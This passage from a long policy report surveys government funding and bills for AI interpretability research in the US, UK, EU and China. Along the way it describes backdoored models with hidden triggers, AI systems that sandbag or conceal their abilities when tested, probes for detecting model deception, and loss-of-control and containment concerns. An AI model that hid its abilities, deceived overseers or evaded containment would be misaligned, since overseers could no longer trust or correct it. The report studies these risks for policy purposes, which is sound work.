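| Causal interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | Yes |
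| Long-horizon failures | Trace a failure back to its cause through a long series of interactions | No |
| Automated interpretability | Produce explanations for different users automatically, and keep checking that they are true | DARPA leaves this open |
| Agentic systems | Work out why an AI agent took a series of actions | Partly |
| AI for scientific discovery | Check the results of systems that know more than the people checking them | No |

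The first challenge is mechanistic interpretability. DARPA wrote that many current methods can show only that a feature mattered. It wants researchers to identify the mechanism responsible, test whether they are right, and turn laboratory demonstrations into tools that an operator could use to predict a model's behaviour and audit it. DARPA also wrote that the same tools might extract new scientific concepts from models trained on scientific data, if those models have learned something that people have not.

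In the second challenge, researchers must work without access to the model's internals. Suppose an AI agent that manages spare parts misreads one message in March, bases a month of orders on it, and leaves a unit without engines in May. Its last action before the failure may have been sensible. An investigator would need a reliable record of the agent's inputs and actions, and a way to test which earlier event caused the failure, for instance by replaying the sequence with one message changed. DARPA wants tools that monitor deployed systems and keep such records, so that operators can establish what went wrong and who was responsible. For an agency that buys a commercial model without its weights, these tools may be more useful than the first challenge, though they would not make the model's internal workings any easier to understand.

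The third challenge responds to DARPA's judgement that interpretability methods do not scale, because experts have to tailor each analysis to one model and one use. An automated system may write fluent but false explanations, and people may then trust it too much. DARPA therefore requires continuous checking of the explanations. This is a change from XAI, which had no direct test of whether an explanation was true.

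The fourth challenge applies to agents, which set goals, make plans, use tools and store memories. Explaining a single output helps little if nobody knows why an agent took a hundred actions in a particular order. DARPA suggests building behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, which might allow an investigator to trace odd behaviour to a particular part of the model or its training. It also wants methods for reconstructing an agent's internal state.

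The fifth challenge is how to check proofs, experiments and hypotheses from AI systems that have surpassed human experts, which has little to do with interpretability. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it, and a chemist can repeat an experiment. Where no quick check exists, DARPA wants better ways to combine the judgements of people and other AI systems, and to test whether those judges are reliable. Counting all five challenges as research into the black-box problem would therefore overstate how much of it AI Forge proposes to do.

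DARPA seems to have reconsidered the last one. It had said it would revise the agenda every six months, and the version for the second round, outlined in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of fifteen. Checking AI-made science has moved to a new fourth heading, "AI Assurance". Two challenges remain under interpretability, one on predicting failures as they emerge and one on establishing what caused them. Neither title mentions a model's internals, and either challenge could cover research on mechanisms or monitoring from outside the model.

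The same page gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Commerce Department (2026) explains that Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Money and awards

DARPA's request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes projects that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, with several awards each year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but not computing. Funding per team per year is close to what DARPA planned for XAI, but XAI ran for four years. A year is short for a team that must hire students, get access to a model, develop a method and demonstrate it.

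According to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page, the agency received nearly 130 responses, which it took as proof of urgent demand across the country. The responses unsurprisingly show that universities want the money, but responding did not commit them to anything. GovSignals lists 129 institutions as participants, including Rutgers, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, which all worked on XAI.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. It collects short proposals and passes them to a governing council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. A university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose between them. No share of the awards is reserved for interpretability.

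In August 2026, the GovSignals website showed no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* says the first round has closed, but neither GovSignals nor DARPA's programme page names a winner or gives a total budget. Since projects run for a year, the first results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

If "several" means six awards a year at the first-round cap, the projects would cost $9 million a year, and an even split among the three original subjects would leave $3 million for interpretability. DARPA budgeted about six times that for XAI in 2019 alone. The $3 million is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be several times higher if later projects are larger, or close to zero in a round where the council prefers other subjects.

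It is also unclear whether any of the money is new. DARPA's programmes end after a few years and free up funds for others, so a new programme need not add to the agency's budget. Extra money from NSF looks unlikely, given the White House's proposals. According to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026), Trump asked Congress in the spring of 2026 for $3.96 billion for the foundation, nearly 55 per cent less than the year before, while directing it to give priority to AI and a few other fields. Congress could refuse the request. But if NSF had to cut more than half its spending while protecting AI, its AI projects would be paid for largely at the expense of other science.

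### The missing research plan

The White House promised to include interpretability in a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which could have guided spending at every agency, not only DARPA. OSTP appears not to have published the plan by early October 2026. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), about a national security technology strategy that OSTP issued in August, mentions an AI plan that the office "still owes", probably this one. The White House list of OSTP's announcements from late July to early October does not include the plan either. The list does include an announcement of more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, which is several hundred times the $9 million a year in the calculation above.

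Until the delayed plan appears, the September 2025 memo is the main government-wide statement that interpretability deserves research funding, and the memo lists interpretability among many other subjects.

### Would DARPA have funded this anyway?

There are good reasons to think that DARPA might have funded the programme without the Action Plan. It had already funded XAI, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had listed interpretability as an optional research priority for the Defense and Commerce departments and NSF. Others in Washington were making similar proposals, including Senator Brian Schatz, who put forward an amendment on interpretability in the same month as the Action Plan. DARPA used the phrase "strategically aligned" with the plan, but an agency that already wanted to do the work would also have good reason to present it as the president's idea.

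A DARPA proposal for the programme from before July 2025 would make this explanation much stronger. In a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, refers to what he has believed "since the conception of this program", but he does not say when that was.

The details of AI Forge suggest that the plan influenced it. The White House named three partners and three subjects, and DARPA launched a programme with the same ones. DARPA could have studied interpretability alone, as a successor to XAI, or worked without NSF and CAISI. Its conversations with the people who wrote the plan are also hard to explain if it only needed something to cite. So the plan probably determined how DARPA organised the programme and when it started. DARPA's interest in opaque AI was older, though, and might have led to some other programme without the plan.

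Two of the programme's three subjects did not depend on the claim about unexplained outputs. An agency can want AI that resists attack or stays within its orders even if it understands the model perfectly, so the White House could have recommended a programme on those two subjects alone. The third, interpretability, would have had little justification without the claim. It accounted for five of the fifteen challenges in the first agenda, including the one on checking AI-made science, and two of the nine in the second.

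## Bills and amendments in Congress that name interpretability

DARPA started AI Forge without an order from Congress, although some members had proposed one. In 2025 Senator Brian Schatz tried to require DARPA to study the internals of AI models, and Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks proposed that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hold a prize competition for interpretability research. Neither proposal had become law by autumn 2026. Other bills list interpretability among many research topics. The main draft law on frontier developers addresses interpretability only through voluntary guidance and prizes.

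### Schatz's amendment to the defence bill

Members of Congress file hundreds of amendments to the annual defence authorisation act because few other bills are so likely to become law. Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, filed amendment SA 2900 in July 2025. It appears in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*.

DARPA would have had 90 days to identify research that could make evaluations of AI models before deployment more robust. Schatz's examples were methods for analysing model internals, ways to detect hidden behaviours that could compromise a mission, and protection against physical tampering and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a chip's power use. In the same 90 days, DARPA would also have had to start work on assessing model reliability, mechanistic interpretability and hardware security. It would have shared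 its findings with other scientists, except where secrecy or national security prevented it, and reported to Congress within a year.

The hidden behaviours Schatz mentions are a better reason for looking inside a model than the Action Plan's argument about prediction. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave normally until it reads a particular phrase. Testers who never type the phrase will see nothing wrong, however many tests they run, but a method that could find the trigger in the model's internal computations would reveal what their tests had missed.

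The amendment was weaker on resources. Schatz specified no sum, and DARPA could have "initiated" research with a workshop or a small study.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning it received the text and left it available for a possible vote. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, does not include the amendment. The closest provision is section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to form a team to work out how it will assess and oversee its AI models. This overlaps with Schatz's wish for better evaluations, but it does not commit the Pentagon to any research on model internals, because officials can assess a model by testing it and reading its documentation. A senator who wanted to revive the amendment would have to offer it again on a later bill.

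### The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act

Senators Hassan (D-NH) and Banks (R-IN) introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, S. 3336, on 3 December 2025. The bill would require DHS to open at least one prize competition on interpretability and at least one on adversarial robustness within 270 days of enactment.

The interpretability competition would have to be relevant to AI products on sale or in wide use, so a method that worked only on a small laboratory model might not win. DHS could invite general frameworks, models built to be interpretable, and basic research, and could run these as separate phases with different contestants. The bill's definition of interpretability includes knowing how outputs change when inputs change, so some entrants could compete without looking inside a model.

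DHS would write the judging criteria, but it would have to consider whether a submission advances principles that apply broadly, whether it makes AI more understandable and reliable in high-risk, high-value uses, and how likely the research is to create standards in government or industry.

In the robustness competition, contestants would build capable models that resist attack in the conditions of at least one high-risk application. Judges could compare these fairly directly by attacking every model in the same way and counting the successful attacks. Interpretability is harder to score. Two teams might explain the same model differently, and the judges would need a way to tell which explanation was true and would have to guess which would one day become a standard. DHS could address this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and rewarding the team that finds it. The bill would allow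 such a contest but doesn't require any measurable target.

Unlike a grant, a prize lets the government pay only for results, without deciding in advance which method is promising. However, contestants have to cover their own costs until they win, which favours researchers who already have computers and access to good models, many of whom work for AI companies.

#### Why Homeland Security

DHS is a surprising choice to run a scientific competition. The bill would require it to consult the Commerce Department, NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Cyber Director and any industry experts it considers relevant. DARPA is not on the list, although it had run the government's largest programme on explaining AI. DHS would make the decisions, and could pay a company, a nonprofit or a state agency to design and run the competitions.

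The sponsors describe both subjects as security research, which fits DHS's work. Committee politics may also have played a part, because bills about DHS go to the Senate committee that oversees it, and Hassan sits on that committee.

DHS would have to report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first competition. The report would cover what the competitions had contributed to the two fields, what gaps remained and what Congress should do next. If the competitions ran at different speeds, DHS might have to report before it had results from both.

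#### What $10 million would pay for

The Hassan-Banks bill would authorise $10 million in total for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year. If the money were split evenly between the bill's two competitions, the interpretability competition would get $5 million, or $1 million a year. DHS would also have to pay for running the competition out of that amount. The $5 million would pay for about three AI Forge projects at that programme's first-round cap.

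Fiscal year 2026, the first of the five the bill covers, ended on 30 September 2026 before the bill had passed. If it became law on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, DHS could wait until 30 September 2027 to open the competitions, leaving only three of the five fiscal years. The authorised total would stay the same, because the bill sets one sum for the whole period.

Even then DHS would have no new money, because the bill only authorises spending. The appropriations committees, which are separate from the one considering S. 3336, may provide less than the authorised sum or nothing.

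DHS could hold a competition without the bill. Hassan and Banks rely on a 1980 prize law, as amended, that already lets federal agencies run such contests. Their bill would make the competition mandatory and give appropriators a figure to work from. It also appears to contain a drafting error. The $10 million is for carrying out "this section", but that section only authorises the $10 million. The sponsors presumably meant the whole Act.

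#### The sponsors' reasons

The bill has no findings or preamble, so the case for it has to come from its supporters' statements. Senator Maggie Hassan said in her office's *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security* that the research would make AI "harder to manipulate and easier to predict" and strengthen defences against adversaries such as China. Her reasoning is close to the Action Plan's, with more emphasis on attackers.

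Banks's statement in the same press release gives no reason for wanting interpretability research. He wanted the government to work with private researchers to "fully understand how the labor market is changing". The most likely explanation is that the quotation was meant for a different bill. *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI's Impact* (2025), from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, reports that Banks and Hassan joined in introducing a bill on AI and the workforce in the same week, which the quotation would suit well.

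Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House in September 2026. He said that adversaries were already looking for ways to manipulate AI systems and that the research would make AI more transparent, predictable and resistant to attack (San Angelo LIVE!, *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had called for public money for interpretability in its 2025 guide, supported the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, said that vulnerable systems were using AI models while "we still do not fully understand how they arrive at their decisions", and warned that an incident could spread through government agencies.

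Carson described the science accurately, but a funding claim that accompanied both bills was less accurate. Hassan's office wrote that the $10 million would be "some of the first significant federal funding" for foundational AI security science, and San Angelo LIVE! used the same words about the House bill. DARPA requested more than twice that amount for its Assured Autonomy programme for 2020 alone. By the time Pfluger introduced his bill, DARPA had also launched AI Forge, which covers both of the bill's subjects. The claim is true only if "foundational AI security science" is defined narrowly enough to exclude these programmes.

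#### Progress so far

The Senate bill has one co-sponsor, Banks. AIP's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, records nothing after the bill's introduction. At the start of September 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Homeland Security committee, and PolicySoup's tracker page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), listed no hearings or amendments. Pfluger's bill gave the proposal a sponsor in each chamber, but only about three months before the Congress was due to end.

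### Interpretability as one topic among many

Some larger bills would allow the government to fund interpretability research without requiring it to. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, S. 3809, in February 2026. NSF would run prize competitions in one or more of sixteen categories, from national security to natural resources. The last category covers eight problems of AI itself, including robustness, privacy and bias. It lists interpretability and explainability separately, and the bill defines neither.

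The bill requires only one competition, on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Winners of any other competition would each get at least $1 million. An interpretability prize could therefore equal a year of the interpretability funding in S. 3336, but NSF might never offer one. The bill authorises no funding, though NSF could ask other agencies, companies and nonprofits to contribute. The sponsors' summary, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026), lists bias mitigation, content provenance and explainability as examples of AI problems to be solved, but not interpretability.

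Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte put almost the same prize programme into the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, in April. This much longer bill would also give CAISI, NIST's testing centre, a statutory basis and authorise $10 million for it in 2027. The section on CAISI lists reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety as the centre's concerns but does not mention interpretability, though CAISI could probably study it under one of those headings.

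H.R. 8516 would authorise its larger sum, $300 million a year from 2027 to 2032, for the Energy Department to spend on AI research. The department would have to fund projects on "algorithmic explainability" as well as other topics, including computer hardware, scientific simulations and large datasets. The bill reserves no share of the money for explainability, so a single small grant might be enough to comply.

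In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracker showed no action on either bill beyond its introduction (AIP, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, 2026; AIP, *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026*, 2026).

### The bills that would regulate developers

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions interpretability twice. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and standards on AI security subjects, including interpretability. The draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all of CAISI's work. The White House science office would run a prize programme whose subjects include "AI interpretability and explainability",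 chip design, border security and modernising old government software.

Neither passage would place a duty on a company. The summary describes the duties separately, and interpretability is not among them:

| What a large frontier developer would have to do | Could it comply without understanding the model's internals? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and protecting model weights | Yes, if it assesses risk by testing what the model can do |
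| Publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since it reports what happened |
| Hire a licensed organisation to audit its compliance and judge whether its framework is adequate | Probably, depending on the auditor's methods |

The requirements would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan asked for tests, reports and audits, and so avoided a requirement that no company could have met. Interpretability could still become a requirement indirectly. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor's methods became obsolete. If interpretability tools became a normal part of a good audit, an auditor who ignored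 them could lose its licence, and developers would have to give auditors whatever access the tools required. This would depend on progress in the science and on CAISI's judgement.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, its main requirements are independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers. The summary of that part of the draft does not mention interpretability. The prizes and the CAISI guidelines are in other parts, so Congress could regulate frontier developers without deciding anything about interpretability research.

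In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment means keeping a system within the limits its operators set. As with DARPA's Assured Autonomy, engineers can work on containment without knowing why a system tries to get past those limits.

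### Intent and failure to pass

A bill's wording is good evidence of what its sponsors were willing to require. Hassan, Banks and Schatz would have required an agency to act on interpretability, whereas Booker and his colleagues would have left that choice to NSF. Counting bills that mention interpretability would hide this difference and count some decisions twice, since Lieu and Obernolte's list of prize categories is the same as Booker's apart from a missing hyphen.

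The wording is much weaker evidence of why the sponsors wanted these things. On the four-step scale, all of these texts name interpretability. Hassan, Pfluger and Carson also argued that the state of the technology creates a need for research, but they did so in press statements, which offices can put together carelessly, as Banks's quotation shows.

The bills' lack of progress does not show that Congress doubted the science. Most bills never leave committee, often because members have no time for them or the leadership has other priorities. Neither chamber voted on whether people understand AI models well enough, and S. 3336 could have stalled without anyone disputing the point. A committee vote to remove the interpretability competition while keeping the robustness one would be much better evidence of doubt. Schatz's amendment is slightly different because Congress passed the act he wanted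 to change. But the Senate could have left the amendment out for lack of time, or because the Action Plan already included similar work for DARPA.

These proposals have not created any duties or provided any money, so they can't explain the funding of AI Forge. Any that have not passed will expire with the current Congress, but they could still have some effect later if members reintroduce them or add them to larger bills, as they did with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

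## Strategies and research funding outside the United States

Britain, the European Union and China have all said that they want AI systems to be easier to understand. Britain has gone furthest in funding research on the internal workings of models. Its AI Security Institute employs a team for this work and has offered grants for it. The European Commission has issued a €15 million call for research on AI that is explainable or robust. China's main policy texts set a research goal and list a risk, but allocate no money to either. None of the three has published a budget for interpretability alone.

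### Britain's explainability principle

The Sunak government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) was Britain's first general policy on the subject, and it had little to do with model internals. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". According to JD Supra's *The UK's New AI Proposals*, an appropriate level is one that gives regulators enough information about AI systems. A medicines regulator could get much of that information from a company's test results and documentation, even if nobody knew how the model computes its answers.

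The official reasons were public trust and compliance with the law. Ministers argued that transparency makes people more willing to adopt AI, and that companies using systems they cannot explain may break the law without realising it. They had acknowledged in a policy paper the previous summer that explaining AI at a technical level was still a research challenge, and that regulators might have to prohibit unexplainable decisions in some settings, such as tribunals.

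The Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023) notes that regulators could at first use their discretion in applying the principle, and that a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles might follow. Parliament had not created that duty by late 2026. In later guidance, the UK government told regulators to interpret the principles within their own remits, and accepted that parts of the guidance might not apply to a regulator whose existing rules already dealt adequately with AI. The principle came with no research money.

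### The AI Security Institute's own research

Sunak's government also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Model internals matter to the institute because it will underestimate how dangerous a model is if the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

The UK AI Security Institute has a White Box Control team that uses mechanistic interpretability to try to detect models that hide their abilities. In an exercise with researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, Zelenka-Martin, Makins and colleagues (2025) found that methods using a model's internals showed promise but could not reliably identify the models that were hiding their abilities. The institute funds the team from its general budget, so the total does not show how much goes to the team.

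### The Alignment Project

The institute funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on getting AI to do what people intend. The news site Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier in its AI Action Plan. British officials were almost certainly planning the fund before that call, since by the launch they had recruited Amazon, Anthropic and Canada's AI Safety Institute as backers.

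In its launch announcement for the Alignment Project, the UK government described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to using AI and said that solving alignment would remove it. On the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute puts more weight on a second reason, loss of control, and warns that future systems might operate in ways that people cannot fully understand or control.

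#### What the institute wanted to know

Interpretability is one of the project's research priorities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Interpretability* page gives the purpose of this research as spotting deception and calls for work on four problems.

The first is lie detection. A common tool is a linear probe. Researchers give a model statements that they know to be true or false, record its internal numbers for each, and find a weighted sum that separates the true statements from the false ones. They can then calculate the same sum while the model answers a new question. The institute wanted to know whether such detectors would still work on more capable models, or on models trained against them. It also asked what the detectors measure, since a probe meant to pick up what the model believes might instead pick up what the model thinks the user believes.

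The second problem is that today's tools may not work on future models. Researchers now work out what a feature inside a network represents largely by looking at which words activate it. This method could fail if models start to do most of their reasoning in internal numbers that they never turn into words. Very capable models may also use concepts that people don't have, so the institute suggested practising on superhuman chess programs.

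Officials also asked for ways to change a model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers, for instance to stop it noticing that it is being tested. They wrote that nobody had yet shown any such method to be "a reliable, central technique". The last problem is whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously, so that developers could train it on them before release.

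The institute made a more cautious case for research than the White House did in the Action Plan. It wrote that interpretability "may be crucial" and warned that current techniques might stop working.

In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute covered interpretability in less detail than scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Staff acknowledged that many of their questions were about scalable oversight and hoped to bring other areas up to the same level of detail later.

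#### Who got the money

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Officials shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new backers, including Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, had raised the fund's total to £27 million. The fund combines public and private money, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000.

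The institute did not say how much went to interpretability. It said the winners came from fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics, and gave three projects as examples. One uses economic theory to design rules for AI systems, and another aims to make the results of training more predictable. The third, which is the closest to interpretability, is run by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This makes the system easier to inspect, but designing such a system is a different task from finding out what an existing network computes. Written reasoning can also leave out what drove a decision, as it did in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment.

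At least one grant went to a question on the interpretability list. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, reports that the British science department is paying for five of its researchers to work full time for two years on models' awareness of being tested. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the project's leaders, had already studied this by intervening on a model's internal representation of being tested, and the British institute cites that work in its interpretability agenda. The new project may well use the same approach, but researchers can also study test awareness by varying the test and observing how the model responds. The ELLIS announcement does not give the method or the amount of the grant.

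When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said a second round would open in summer 2026. By August it said on its website that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Its *Grants* page describes two smaller schemes it had by then. The Challenge Fund, open since March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for AI safety and security research, and the other scheme supports 20 projects on risks to society from AI in areas such as finance and healthcare. Neither description mentions interpretability, but the Challenge Fund accepts proposals outside its listed topics, so it could still fund interpretability research.

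### Britain's 2026 proposals on human control

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on testing AI systems, research and technical standards. This is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Some of it will probably pay for work on model internals, but the Treasury did not divide the sum among the three purposes or among research topics.

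A month later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
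- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's reason was that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. His announcement does not mention interpretability, but the first guardrail raises the problem that the institute wants its lie detectors to solve, which is that a system may conceal that it is going wrong. Independent experts might then need access to a model's internals under the third guardrail, and the announcement leaves open whether developers would have to provide it.

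The proposal followed a letter that the institute had sent Burnham on 29 November. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of Burnham reading parts of it to a parliamentary committee. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Its leaders also wrote, in a passage quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

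That claim is about controlling models, and better interpretability might not be enough to change it. A developer could discover why a model misbehaves and still have no reliable way to stop it. The letter influenced Burnham's speech, since he quoted it at length and said the intervention had come partly from the institute. It can't have led to the £120 million, which the Treasury had announced five weeks earlier. The compact is still a proposal, with no agreed text or research fund.

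### The European Union's research call

The EU funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, its programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission publishes topics with budgets, and groups of universities and companies compete for the money. One topic has explainability in its title.

The Commission had planned to spend more on it. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, listed a €30 million funding topic due to open on 15 November 2023 in *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. The Commission cancelled it and two other topics before anyone could apply. Projects would have had to start from an early concept and finish with technology tested at least in a laboratory, so the money was meant more for engineering than for basic science.

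A topic with the same name opened on 23 April 2024 with half the budget. Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation for Indian researchers, lists €15 million, or €7.5 million per project, and a deadline of 18 September. The topic was one of four in a €72.5 million call. The largest offered €50 million for extending the capabilities of large AI models, according to Welcomeurope's *A human centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies*. The Commission therefore offered over three times as much for that work as for explainable and robust AI.

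The European Commission's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* gave trust as the official reason. It said that trustworthy systems must be safe and reliable in real conditions, and must give "adequate, meaningful and complete explanations when relevant", or insights into causality, in line with people's rights. Nobody could completely explain a large neural network's output in 2024, but "when relevant" gave applicants some flexibility, and a team studying a network's mechanisms could have applied on the basis of causality.

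Applicants could also propose projects that did not address explainability. FASI's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2025) reproduces the condition that each project contribute to "one of the following outcomes", of which the first is robustness and reliability and the second is explainability, accountability and transparency. The budget would pay for two projects at €7.5 million each, and both could have been about robustness. The Commission expected to tell applicants the results in December 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. The budget is evidence only of a call for proposals, and the winners' project descriptions would be needed to establish whether the EU funded any research on explainability.

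### China's plan and safety framework

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, nine months after the Obama administration's research plan. Its list of goals for basic theory called for advances in machine learning that would produce highly interpretable AI with a strong ability to handle cases unlike those it was trained on. The goal was part of an effort to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the list did not give trust or safety as a reason for it. The State Council set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the country's core AI industry by that year, but no sum for interpretability.

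The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic science, later began a major research plan for "explainable and generalisable" AI methods, and Chinese researchers now acknowledge its grants in their papers. The name pairs the same two goals as the 2017 plan, which may well be the source of the idea. Because the research plan covers both goals, even its total spending would not show how much went to interpretability.

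By 2024 Chinese officials were also treating poor explainability as a danger. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed it first among the risks from models and algorithms. The framework described deep learning's reasoning as a "black-box or grey-box" process whose outputs are unpredictable and hard to trace. If something goes wrong, engineers may be unable to correct it quickly, and investigators may be unable to establish who is responsible. The committee recommended that developers keep improving explainability, with explanations that accurately reflect how a system produced its result, which is a stricter standard than DARPA applied in its Explainable AI programme.

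The inference from poor explainability to unpredictable outputs has the same weakness here as in the Action Plan. The point about tracing faults is stronger, because an engineer who doesn't know what caused an error can't be sure a correction has removed it.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), from a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, and that it introduced different measures for different levels of risk. Poor explainability is still on the framework's list of risks. The standards committee, TC260, also gave more attention to loss of control and made preventing it one of the framework's principles. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a European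 expert on Chinese standards, adds that version 2.0 has technical recommendations for every stage of a system's life, whereas version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, users and others.

Neither version is law or carries a research budget. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a governance "toolbox" that served as a basis for more detailed rules. That role could be important, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, considers TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. A later standard could make the advice on explainability mandatory for companies.

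### How much of the money is for interpretability

| Funding | Date | Stage reached | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU topic, €30 million | Planned for November 2023 | Cancelled before opening | Robustness |
| EU topic, €15 million | April to September 2024 | Call closed, with results due that December | Robustness; a project could ignore explainability |
| UK Challenge Fund, up to £200,000 per project | From March 2025 | Call for proposals | AI safety and security in general |
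| UK Alignment Project, £27 million | Launched July 2025 | 60 grants announced | Oversight, control, economics, learning theory and other subjects |
| Extra money for the UK AI Security Institute, £120 million | October 2026 | Announced by the Treasury | Testing, standards and all other research |

Other governments have joined these schemes without publishing separate sums for interpretability. Canada's AI Safety Institute supported the Alignment Project from the start, and its Australian counterpart joined later. Dham and Garg explain in *EU-INDIA R&I Cooperation* that India's science department chose the EU's explainability topic, which also covers robustness, as one of those for which it would help fund Indian participants.

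Adding up the table would greatly overstate what governments spend on interpretability. The share spent on interpretability is easiest to estimate for the Alignment Project, because the institute has published the full list of winners. An estimate would require identifying which of the 60 projects study model internals, finding the size of their grants, and deciding whether to count borderline cases such as the ELLIS project on test awareness.

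## Laws that require explanations or transparency

Congress has passed none of the proposals on interpretability described above, but other legislatures have passed laws requiring explanations or transparency. The European Union, South Korea and Colorado require organisations to explain some AI-assisted decisions. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks. A company can probably comply with all of these laws without understanding its models' internal computations, although the EU's highest court has set a standard of accuracy for explanations that could be hard to meet with a neural network.

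Legislators may have assumed that explanations were technically available, or they may have deliberately written duties that documentation and stated reasons can satisfy. The drafting history supports the second reading more, but some drafters seem to have thought that a company can always find out the main reasons for an output.

### The dispute over the GDPR

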